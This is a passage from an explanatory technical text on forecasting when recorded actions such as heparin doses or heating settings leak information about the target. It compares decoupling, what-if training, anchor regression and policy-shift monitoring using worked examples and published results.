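We can calculate how much in the room example. We use a decoupled model that carries its estimate forward with $\hat y(t+1) = a\,\hat y(t) + \beta\,u(t)$, where $a$ must be positive. The model receives an exact temperature only at every second step, and we train it to forecast the next reading. The model with the lowest error on the log has $a = 0.77$ and $\beta = -0.06$. The next table compares it with a regression that can give each input any weight, and with the room's true equation.

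| Two-step forecast | Weight on the latest heating | Error, thermostat running | Error, both heater settings random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted regression | −0.18 | 0.565 | 0.811 |
| Decoupled model | −0.06 | 0.589 | 0.856 |
| True equation | 0.30 | 0.642 | 0.642 |

Decoupling has brought the heating's weight closer to its true value, but the sign is still wrong, and the model does slightly worse than the unrestricted regression when heating is random. The model can't infer the temperature from the heating, so training has distorted both $a$ and $\beta$ in a way that recovers some of the benefit of doing so.

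If a physicist uses outside knowledge to fix $\beta$ at 0.3, the same training on the same sparse readings recovers $a = 0.95$ exactly. Recording the temperature at every step would also work, because the decoupled model would then be the one-step regression that gives the right weights.

NESDE stayed accurate when the policy changed in its hardest simulation, so a distortion of this size isn't inevitable. Heparin acts on clotting through other processes in the body, so Belogolovsky and colleagues also set its direct effect on the aPTT to zero and let the infusion change only the hidden part of the state. This probably limits leaks, because a raised infusion is a sign of fast clotting now, but it can change the model's aPTT forecast only later. Decoupling the infusion doesn't prevent leaks through the 42 other facts NESDE receives about each patient, if any of them reflect a doctor's suspicion.

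#### Anchoring the model with moments of no action

Liang and colleagues, who used the braking car example, split each transition into two stages. The action first changes the state, and the environment then evolves without further influence from the action. Many such splits would fit the data equally well, so their model copies the state unchanged through the first stage whenever the action is zero. The model therefore learns how the environment evolves by itself from records with zero action, and it can attribute the remaining change in other records to the action.

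Liang and colleagues tested this on a simulated oscillator in which an action changes the velocity. They trained on 100,000 transitions and compared the model's intermediate state with the true state just after the action:

| Share of zero actions in the training data | Error in the state after the action | Correlation with the action's true effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.043 | 0.346 |
| 0.40 | 0.0109 | 0.973 |

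The error in predicting the next state stayed between 0.00022 and 0.00024, so testing on ordinary held-out data would not have revealed the difference. These figures come from a single training run.

In their robot-control experiments, Liang and colleagues obtained the necessary data by replacing a tenth of the agent's actions with zero, but a hospital can't randomly stop one heparin infusion in ten. Some controls have no neutral value. The method also assumes that the recorded state contains everything that influenced the action.

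### Training for what-if prediction

Schulam and Saria's experiment separates the effect of the training objective from that of the model's form. They simulated a health marker, which is high in healthy patients, over 24 hours in hospital. Without treatment, the marker either kept declining, declined and then levelled off, or stayed stable, depending on the patient's hidden class. Treatment raised the marker for two hours.

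Policies A and B based treatment on the average of the last two hours' recorded values. A weighted this average by −0.5 and B by +0.5, so A was more likely to treat sicker patients and B healthier ones. Policy C used the same rule as A but multiplied the chance of treatment by 0.2, 0.9 or 0.5, depending on the patient's class, which was not recorded.

Schulam and Saria fitted a mixture of three flexible curves in two ways. The ordinary version predicted the marker from the patient's history, averaging over whatever treatments came later. The what-if version included those later treatments in training, estimated their effect, and then forecast the marker with no further treatment. Its training objective has one part for the outcomes and another for when and how people chose treatments. If those choices depended only on recorded history, the outcome part alone gives the what-if forecast, so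 nobody has to specify the treatment policy.

They scored every model on the same patients at the twelfth hour. Patients counted as at risk if their marker would have ended below zero without treatment.

| | Trained under A | Trained under B | Trained under C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: average shift in risk score from A | 0 | 0.083 | 0.162 |
| What-if: average shift in risk score from A | 0 | 0.001 | 0.128 |
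| Ordinary: AUROC | 0.853 | 0.832 | 0.806 |
| What-if: AUROC | 0.872 | 0.872 | 0.829 |

The form of the model was the same throughout, so the stability between policies A and B came from the training objective. The what-if model also did better under policy A, because the task was to make predictions for untreated patients, and ordinary training had produced predictions for patients under usual care.

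Under policy C, the what-if model failed too. Doctors in that simulation treated patients whose decline would level off far more often than those who would keep declining. Nothing in the record explained this difference, so the objective could not adjust for it, and the model could attribute to the treatment a recovery that was due to the patients' class. Changing the objective cannot fix a leak that comes from unrecorded information. The what-if model still had a higher AUROC than the ordinary one, but its ranking of patients changed more between training under A and training under C, with a rank correlation of 0.562 compared with 0.640 for the ordinary model.

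Schulam and Saria also applied their method to 428 intensive-care patients with signs of kidney failure, some of whom received dialysis. They could measure the accuracy of forecasts only for the treatments patients had received. They write that they could not numerically evaluate the forecasts for other treatments without data from a new experiment.

#### Training on altered actions

The training data for robot world models also contains few examples of what would have happened if the robot had moved differently. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) start with recordings in which most attempts succeed, so a model can learn to show an object rising even when the gripper misses it. The researchers change where a recorded movement ends, recalculate the path, and use their world model to generate a video of the result.

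No true video exists for the altered movement, but people can still spot some errors, such as a floating cup. Li and colleagues trained a second model on human judgements of such defects, using 31,600 videos, then used its scores to train the world model further. Three annotators judged the results on 160 altered movements without knowing which model had made each video.

| | Before this training | After |
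|---|---|---|
| Videos with an implausible interaction | 48.1% | 6.3% |
| Videos with a defective object | 31.9% | 3.1% |
| Overall quality score on recorded actions, out of 100 | 72.8 | 72.5 |

On recorded actions, the overall score fell slightly, but the videos matched the real recordings slightly better. A developer who tested only those actions would have seen little benefit from the extra training.

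DreamTrue also predicted how often four robot controllers would succeed at simulated tasks. Its predicted success rates were off by 7.08 percentage points on average, compared with 12.92 for Ctrl-World, another world model. Of 144 failed attempts, DreamTrue showed 12 as successes and Ctrl-World showed 26. The altered actions may explain only part of the gap, because the two models differ in many ways and Li and colleagues did not run the same test on DreamTrue before the extra training.

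The method rewards videos that look plausible, even if they predict the wrong outcome. If the gripper would miss the cup by a centimetre, a convincing video of a successful grasp could still score well. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen when part of the scene is out of view. Also, the fault they corrected was mostly that the model ignored the action. Judging plausibility would do little for a heparin forecaster, because 45 and 65 seconds are both plausible clotting times.

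#### Bounds when the reasons are missing

When the reasons for choosing a control setting are unrecorded and nobody can vary the control, a log can still limit the range of possible effects. In the coin-flip example near the start, the demonstrator chose action 1 in half the records, and the outcome in those records was always 1. If somebody had imposed action 1 throughout, that half would have come out the same. In the other half, the outcome could have been anything from always 0 to always 1. The chance of outcome 1 under an imposed action 1 therefore lies between 1/2 and 1. The range can't be any narrower, because the chance is 1/2 in one of the two worlds that produced identical logs and 1 in the other.

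Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, extend this idea to robots. They consider demonstrations from a robot that had sensors the learning robot lacks. The effects of the learner's actions can't be determined from such records, however many there are, so they calculate an upper limit $\bar V(s)$ on the total reward obtainable from a state $s$:

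$$\bar V(s) = \max_x \Big[ P(x \mid s)\big(r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,\bar V(s')\big) + \big(1 - P(x \mid s)\big)\big(r_{\max} + \gamma \max_{s'} \bar V(s')\big) \Big]$$

For the share $P(x \mid s)$ of records in which the demonstrator took action $x$, the formula uses the average recorded reward $r$ and the states that followed. For the rest, it assumes the best possible reward and next state. The factor $\gamma < 1$ gives later rewards less weight. In practice, the calculation needs several approximations, such as replacing the outer maximum with an average over recorded actions.

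While the robot learns by trial and error, Juliani and colleagues use the limits as hints about which states to explore, not as a forecast. The next table gives a simulated hopping robot's best scores when different readings were missing. The network with memory used no demonstrations.

| Missing readings | No hints | Hints from the upper limit | Network with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thigh angle | 1,450 | 2,762 | 2,432 |
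| Four angular velocities | 372 | 1,442 | 3,468 |
| Torso angle and all joint angles | 304 | 305 | 460 |

With all the readings available, the robot scored about 3,300. Scores varied widely between runs, so the smaller differences mean little. The network with memory probably did so well without the velocities because it could work them out from successive angles. A longer history can therefore sometimes replace a missing measurement. When the robot lacked the angles, neither method taught it to hop.

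## Choosing how much accuracy to give up for robustness

A developer who can neither record the doctor's reasons nor randomise doses may still want the forecast to use the dose, because it improves predictions under the current policy. The developer then has to choose how much weight to give it. More weight reduces errors now but increases them if the doctors change their habits. This compromise is only available for forecasts, because advice about which dose to give has to rest on the drug's effect alone.

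### Treating the future policy as uncertain

In the clotting example, the forecast $\alpha X + \beta U$ combines a bedside reading with a change in dose, and doctors follow $U = \kappa Y + b$ with a slope of −0.8. Suppose the developer doesn't know the future slope $\kappa'$, but expects it to be −0.8 on average, with variance $v$. The expected error is then

$$(1-\alpha+0.8\beta)^2 + 0.5\,\alpha^2 + (0.16+v)\,\beta^2$$

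This is the training error plus $v\beta^2$. Not knowing the slope has the same effect as adding noise of variance $v$ to the dose, so the best weight on the dose shrinks:

$$\alpha = 2m, \qquad \beta = -\frac{0.8\,m}{0.16+v}, \qquad m = \frac{1}{3 + 0.64/(0.16+v)}$$

| Variance $v$ allowed for | Weight on $X$ | Weight on $U$ | Error, training policy | Error at slope 0 | Error at slope +0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
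| 0 | 0.286 | −0.714 | 0.143 | 0.633 | 1.776 |
| 0.16 | 0.400 | −0.500 | 0.160 | 0.480 | 1.120 |
| 0.48 | 0.500 | −0.313 | 0.203 | 0.391 | 0.703 |
| Control ignored | 0.667 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The first step down the table adds 0.017 to the error under the training policy and takes 0.656 off the error after a reversal. The error under the training policy is lowest at full weight, and the curve is flat near that minimum, so a small move away from full weight adds very little error. The last step adds 0.130 to the error under the training policy.

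We can't estimate $v$ from a log made under one policy. The value has to come from people who know what might change, or from comparing how strongly doctors react at several hospitals. A variance of 0.16 means a standard deviation of 0.4, so if the slope is normally distributed, it will be between −1.2 and −0.4 about two-thirds of the time. With a variance of 0.48, the slope has about a 1% chance of being above +0.8.

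Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Anchor regression* that, in general, guarding against added noise in the inputs amounts to a ridge penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Here the developer would penalize only the weight on the control, and would have to choose the strength of the penalty by judgement, because held-out error is always lowest with no penalty.

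Some developers would rather limit the worst error than the average one. If $\kappa'$ could take any value, any non-zero weight on the dose allows an unlimited error, so the only safe choice is to ignore the dose. Ignoring it is also best if the slope could be anywhere from −0.8 to 0, because at slope 0 the dose is pure noise and no forecast can have an error below 0.333. If the slope will stay between −1.2 and −0.4, however, weights of 0.5 on the reading and −0.625 on the dose keep the error at or below 0.25 over the whole range, where the original model's error reaches 0.306. In exchange, the error under the training policy rises to 0.188.

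If the control affects the target, its weight should shrink towards the effect and not towards zero. In the heated room, the weight of −0.65 on the heating consists of an effect of 0.3 and a leak of −0.95. Halving the leak gives −0.175:

| Weight on the heating | Error, thermostat running | Error, heating set at random |
|---|---|---|
| −0.65 (full leak) | 0.789 | 1.691 |
| −0.175 (half the leak) | 0.902 | 1.353 |
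| 0.3 (effect only) | 1.240 | 1.240 |

The model in the middle row is a reasonable compromise for someone who only wants to predict tomorrow's temperature. However, a program that used it to control the heating would still turn the heater down when trying to warm the room.

### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler and colleagues' own method lets past variation between groups of records decide which changes to guard against. It needs an *anchor*, a variable such as the hospital or the year that influences the system and that nothing in the system influences. Let $r$ be the forecast's error on a record, and $\bar r_A$ the part of it that is linearly predictable from the anchor. If the anchor is the hospital, $\bar r_A$ is the average error at that hospital. The method picks the weights that minimise

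$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r - \bar r_A)^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\bar r_A^{\,2}\big]$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the method is ordinary least squares. With $\gamma = 0$, it ignores the differences between hospitals, which amounts to adjusting for the hospital. As $\gamma$ grows, the method allows less systematic error at any one hospital, and in the limit it becomes the instrument calculation used earlier with the electricity price. An ordinary regression program can do this after the user multiplies the hospital averages in the data by $\sqrt{\gamma}$.

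Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in a linear system, this objective equals the worst mean squared error over a definite set of changes. The changes add some amount to the variables, in the directions in which the anchor moved them during training, and up to $\sqrt\gamma$ times as far. One of their examples works well as a dosing problem. Two hospitals, $A = \pm 1$, differ in their usual dose $D$, and a hidden reason $H$ influences both the dose and the outcome:

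$$D = A + H + \varepsilon_D, \qquad Y = D + 2H + \varepsilon_Y$$

$H$ and all the noise terms have variance 1. The dose's true effect is 1, so any weight above that is leak. Solving these equations gives the dose a weight of $(4+\gamma)/(2+\gamma)$ and the following errors when a new hospital's usual dose differs from the average by a fixed amount.

| $\gamma$ | Weight on the dose | No difference | Differs by 1.8 | Differs by 2.24 | Differs by 5 |
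|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 8.00 | 28.00 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 5.44 | 14.33 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 4.43 | 6.06 |
| Unlimited (true effect) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

With $\gamma = 5$, the guarantee covers differences up to $\sqrt5$, or about 2.24, and no other weight has a lower worst-case error over that range. The true effect is the best choice only when the difference exceeds about 3.5. A forecaster who uses it from the start gives up accuracy to protect against changes that may never happen.

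The paper offers a second interpretation of $\gamma$ that can guide the choice without a causal model. If the variables are jointly Gaussian, $\gamma = 3.84$ minimises the 95th percentile of the mean squared error across values of the anchor. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) extends the method to nonlinear relations, so a developer can use a random forest or a neural network, although the anchor and the hidden variables must still act linearly.

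Comparing the values at the two ends of the scale also provides a check for leaks. In the table, these values are 2.00 and 1.00, and they differ because of $H$. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that if the two values are equal, no hidden confounder links the inputs to the target. The proof assumes a linear system without feedback loops, an anchor that influences every input, and no effects that happen to cancel out.

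The guarantee does not cover a dosing policy that reverses. A hospital that gives every patient an extra 10 percent of the usual range adds the same amount to each dose, but if its doctors react differently to clotting, the amount added depends on each patient's clotting, which the theorem excludes. The penalty may also be unaffected by this kind of change. In the previous section's example, with half the records at slope −0.8 and half at slope 0, the average error at each hospital is zero whatever the weights, so anchor regression returns the least-squares weight of −0.357 for every $\gamma$. Methods that penalise differences in *mean squared error* between hospitals, such as risk extrapolation (REx), do change the weight, and they drop the dose altogether if the penalty is strong enough.

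### The evidence for using every input

The largest direct test went against the advice so far, which has been to be cautious about inputs that don't cause the target. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) used 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset covered several domains, such as racial groups for the diabetes task, and they trained models in some domains and tested them in another.

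They sorted the inputs of each task by hand. "Causal" inputs almost certainly influence the target, and it is hard to see how the target could influence them. The "arguably causal" set adds inputs that plausibly influence the target, even if the target may also influence them. For diabetes, four of the 25 inputs counted as causal (education, former smoking, sex and marital status), while obesity counted only as arguably causal. They then tuned a wide range of methods on each set, training about 42,000 models for the main results.

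In all 16 tasks, models with all the inputs had the best accuracy in both the old and the new domains, within the margin of error. Their accuracy also didn't drop more between domains than that of the causal models, and in seven tasks it dropped significantly less. In the eight tasks with enough training domains, REx and four other causally motivated methods never improved on ordinary models with the arguably causal inputs.

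Nastl and Hardt report a result that is directly relevant to leaks. In five tasks, they identified inputs that the target influences, as clotting influences a doctor's dose. Models using only these inputs sometimes did extremely badly in the new domain, but adding the inputs to the causal ones improved accuracy there in all five tasks.

However, the comparison is largely between models with little information and models with a lot. In seven tasks the causal models did little more than predict the more common answer for everyone, and in two hospital tasks they had only five of the 7,491 inputs. Nastl and Hardt don't dispute the theory, but they question whether its assumptions hold in data like these. In their own simulations, causal inputs did best only when the shift was strong. They suggest that causal methods may prove useful for predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital, where asthmatics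 lose their intensive care.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, offer an explanation. Suppose a hidden factor influences both the inputs and the target, and domains differ in how common its values are. A state's economic policy, for instance, may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. An input that doesn't cause the target can still reveal the hidden factor, so including it makes the relation between inputs and target more stable across domains. They tested five methods on eight of the same datasets. These are the average accuracies in the new domains, in percent:

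| Method | Causal inputs | Arguably causal inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Small neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO (minimises the worst group's error) | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM (seeks one rule that is best in every domain) | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| REx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Most of the gain comes from adding the arguably causal inputs. Adding the rest helps XGBoost and IRM but slightly hurts the other three methods, so "use everything" fits these results less well than it fits Nastl and Hardt's. The evidence for the hidden-factor explanation is also indirect. Reddy and colleagues found that the inputs, the target and the relation between them all differed across domains in every dataset. Hidden factors would produce that pattern, but so would different rules, such as the differences they mention in states' eligibility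 rules for food stamps.

#### A new mix of patients or a new policy

The explanation assumes that the hidden factor becomes more or less common while its effect on the inputs stays the same. This assumption matters a great deal for controls. In a hospital, it means that the patients change while the doctors keep the same habits.

Under that kind of change, a leak helps the forecast. Suppose the clotting model moves to a hospital where clotting times are on average 2 units higher, while the doctors react to clotting exactly as before. The forecast misses a share $1-\alpha-\beta\kappa$ of any such shift. This share is 1/7 for the model with the dose, whose error rises from 0.143 to 0.224, and 1/3 for the model without it, whose error rises from 0.333 to 0.778. The doctors have noticed that these patients are different, and the doses they choose reflect this. Rothenhäusler and colleagues report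 a similar result from another simulation, where the true causal effect gave worse forecasts than least squares under a shift in the hidden variable, however large the shift.

Reversing the policy changes how the hidden state affects the dose, which makes the extra input misleading. Nastl and Hardt suggest that using all inputs works best because domains often contain the same kinds of cases in different proportions, so one classifier is best for all of them. After a reversal, the same reading and dose correspond to a different clotting time, so no single classifier can be best for both policies. Nastl and Hardt's results therefore apply to a new hospital with similar habits, and probably to inputs that biology ties to the target, such as the high blood pressure that diabetes can cause. They don't apply to a dose that a new program sets by a new rule.

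Experiments that do reverse a correlation give the opposite result. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added an artificial correlation to clinical data and flipped it in the test set. When the correlation was extreme, ordinary training did worse than chance. Methods designed for new domains did better, but still poorly compared with a model trained without the artificial signal. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) used pictures of digits whose colour usually matched the label. Standard methods were accurate wherever the correlation between colour and label was positive and failed where it was reversed. Adding a domain with a weaker positive correlation didn't fix this, but adding one with a reversed correlation largely did. For a dosing model, records from one hospital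 with the opposite habit may help more than records from many similar hospitals.

Benchmarks built from natural differences seldom reverse the misleading correlation. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that in one well-known collection, the test images are several years newer than the training images, but the misleading correlation is unchanged. When ordinary training performs best on such benchmarks, that is little evidence of how well it would work for a control whose policy could flip.

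### The cost of removing every trace of the control

A common remedy in deep learning is to force a model's predictions to be uncorrelated with a confounder. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026) argue in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* that this removes too much information. If age changes the brain, and those changes raise the risk of a disorder, a model whose predictions can't vary with age has to discard some of the useful information in the scan. They write that accuracy "can collapse" when the confounder is closely tied to the outcome. They also prove that the constraint doesn't generally remove the bias it is meant to remove.

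They give no single figure for the loss of accuracy, but the clotting example does. A forecast from $X$ and $U$ is uncorrelated with the dose only if it gives both the same weight. The best such forecast has an error of 0.943, compared with 0.333 for one that ignores the dose. The dose tracks clotting so closely that a forecast uncorrelated with the dose is nearly uncorrelated with clotting as well. If the model receives only the bedside reading, the constraint forces it to output a constant, and the error is 1.

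Makar and colleagues avoid this by first re-weighting the training records so that the misleading factor and the label are independent, and only then penalising dependence on the factor. In the re-weighted clotting records, the dose would be independent of clotting, and a forecast based on the bedside reading would satisfy the constraint without losing accuracy. They also prove that using the penalty without the re-weighting produces inaccurate models.

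Pfeuffer and colleagues instead refit the last layer of a trained network so that its prediction is the sum of an image term and a confounder term, then average over the confounder. They tested this on UK Biobank brain scans, predicting high alcohol consumption after resampling the training data to link it strongly with age. On test data without that link, an ordinary network had an AUROC of about 0.62, compared with about 0.70 after training on balanced data. Adding the confounder term recovered most of the difference, provided that the network and its last layer were trained on separate data. The method requires measurements of the confounder, and Pfeuffer and colleagues show that noisy measurements correct the bias only partly.

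### Adapting to the new policy

The hospital uses a compromise weight because it doesn't know what the new policy will be. Once it knows, it can recompute the weights. After a reversal to +0.8, the best weights are 2/7 on the reading and +5/7 on the dose, and the error returns to 0.143.

One way to get there is to re-weight the old records so that they resemble the new policy. Each record counts in proportion to

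$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}(u \mid y)}{p_{\text{old}}(u \mid y)}$$

With unlimited data, training on the re-weighted log restores the 0.143. Makar and colleagues' weights are a version of this in which the new policy does not depend on the label. They assume that the log contains every combination the new distribution requires, and they warn that weighted estimates vary a lot. This is a serious problem for the clotting records, where the weights have finite variance only if the slope moves by less than about 0.28. After a full reversal, a handful of records in which a doctor lowered the dose for fast-clotting blood would dominate the training.

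It works better to keep the part of the model that the policy doesn't touch:

$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x, u) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x)\; p_{\text{new}}(u \mid y)$$

The old log supplies the first factor, the forecast from the reading alone, which has a variance of 1/3. The new policy supplies the second. At a slope of +0.8, the dose is equivalent to a measurement of clotting with noise variance $0.16/0.64 = 0.25$. Adding the precisions gives $3 + 4 = 7$, so the error is again 1/7, but this method doesn't rely on rare records. If the new policy is a program, the hospital can read the rule from its code. If the rule is a fixed schedule, the hospital should drop the dose from the forecast.

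When people set the doses, the hospital has to measure the new slope. It could estimate the slope from ten blood samples, each drawn just as somebody changes the dose, with a standard error of about 0.14 if the scatter around the rule is unchanged. Using that estimate gives an average error of about 0.15. Refitting both weights from scratch on the same ten records would also work well, with an average error of about 0.18, but only because this model has two weights. A network with thousands of weights can't learn a new policy from ten records unless the policy is a separate part of the network.

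All of this assumes the patients and the drug are the same as before. If the dose has had time to act, the model also needs the drug's effect, which none of these steps can supply.

### Setting the weight and watching the policy

Let $p$ be the share of forecasts that people will receive under a changed policy before anyone notices and updates the model. Let $c$ be the cost of a given squared error after the change, relative to its cost before. It may be well above 1 if the change comes with less supervision. The sensible weight minimises

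$$(1-p)\,\text{MSE}_{\text{old}} + p\,c\,\text{MSE}_{\text{new}}$$

For a choice between the original clotting model and one without the dose, the break-even value of $p$ follows from the first and last rows of the trade-off table. Above these values, dropping the dose is better:

| Change of policy | Errors cost the same | Errors after the change cost ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| To a fixed schedule (slope 0) | 39% | 6% |
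| To a reversed rule (slope +0.8) | 12% | 1.3% |

An intermediate weight on the dose usually gives a lower average error than either the original model or the model without the dose. If a tenth of the forecasts will come after a reversal and all errors count equally, the best weight is −0.40, with an average error of 0.247. The original model would average 0.306, and the model without the dose 0.333. For a possible switch to a fixed schedule with the same $p$, the best weight is −0.61, close to the original model's weight.

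The size of $p$ depends as much on how quickly staff notice a reversal as on how often reversals happen. Suppose the rule reverses once in two years and the staff catch it within two weeks. Then $p$ is about 0.02, the original model averages 0.176, and the best compromise only improves this to 0.172. A hospital that would take a year to notice should give the dose little or no weight. If nobody can say how the policy might change, or if a single bad forecast could kill a patient, the worst-case calculation is the better guide, and it usually results in leaving the leak out.

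The relation between the inputs gives the earliest warning because it changes before any laboratory result arrives. A small model that predicts the dose from the other inputs can track this relation. In the clotting example, the model's mean squared error is 0.373 under the training policy, 0.587 after a switch to a fixed schedule and 2.080 after a reversal. New kinds of patients can also raise the error, so an alarm is a reason to ask the staff what has changed.

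The second check is to run a model without the dose in the background and compare its forecasts with the main model's as results arrive. Normally the model with the dose is more accurate. After a switch to a fixed schedule, the model without it pulls ahead, and its lead takes about 26 results to reach two standard errors. After a reversal, it takes about ten. The comparison should be separate for each ward or decision-maker, because an average can hide a change in one team's habits. Doctors also order more tests for patients who worry them, so the results over-represent those patients.

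Some changes can be detected without statistics. Whoever maintains the model should be told about a new protocol or new pump software before it takes effect. Hiding the forecasts for a small random group of patients would show how much doctors have started relying on them to choose doses.

When an alarm turns out to be correct, the hospital can rely on the bedside reading alone, then start using the dose as an input again once a few new blood tests have shown how the staff now set it.
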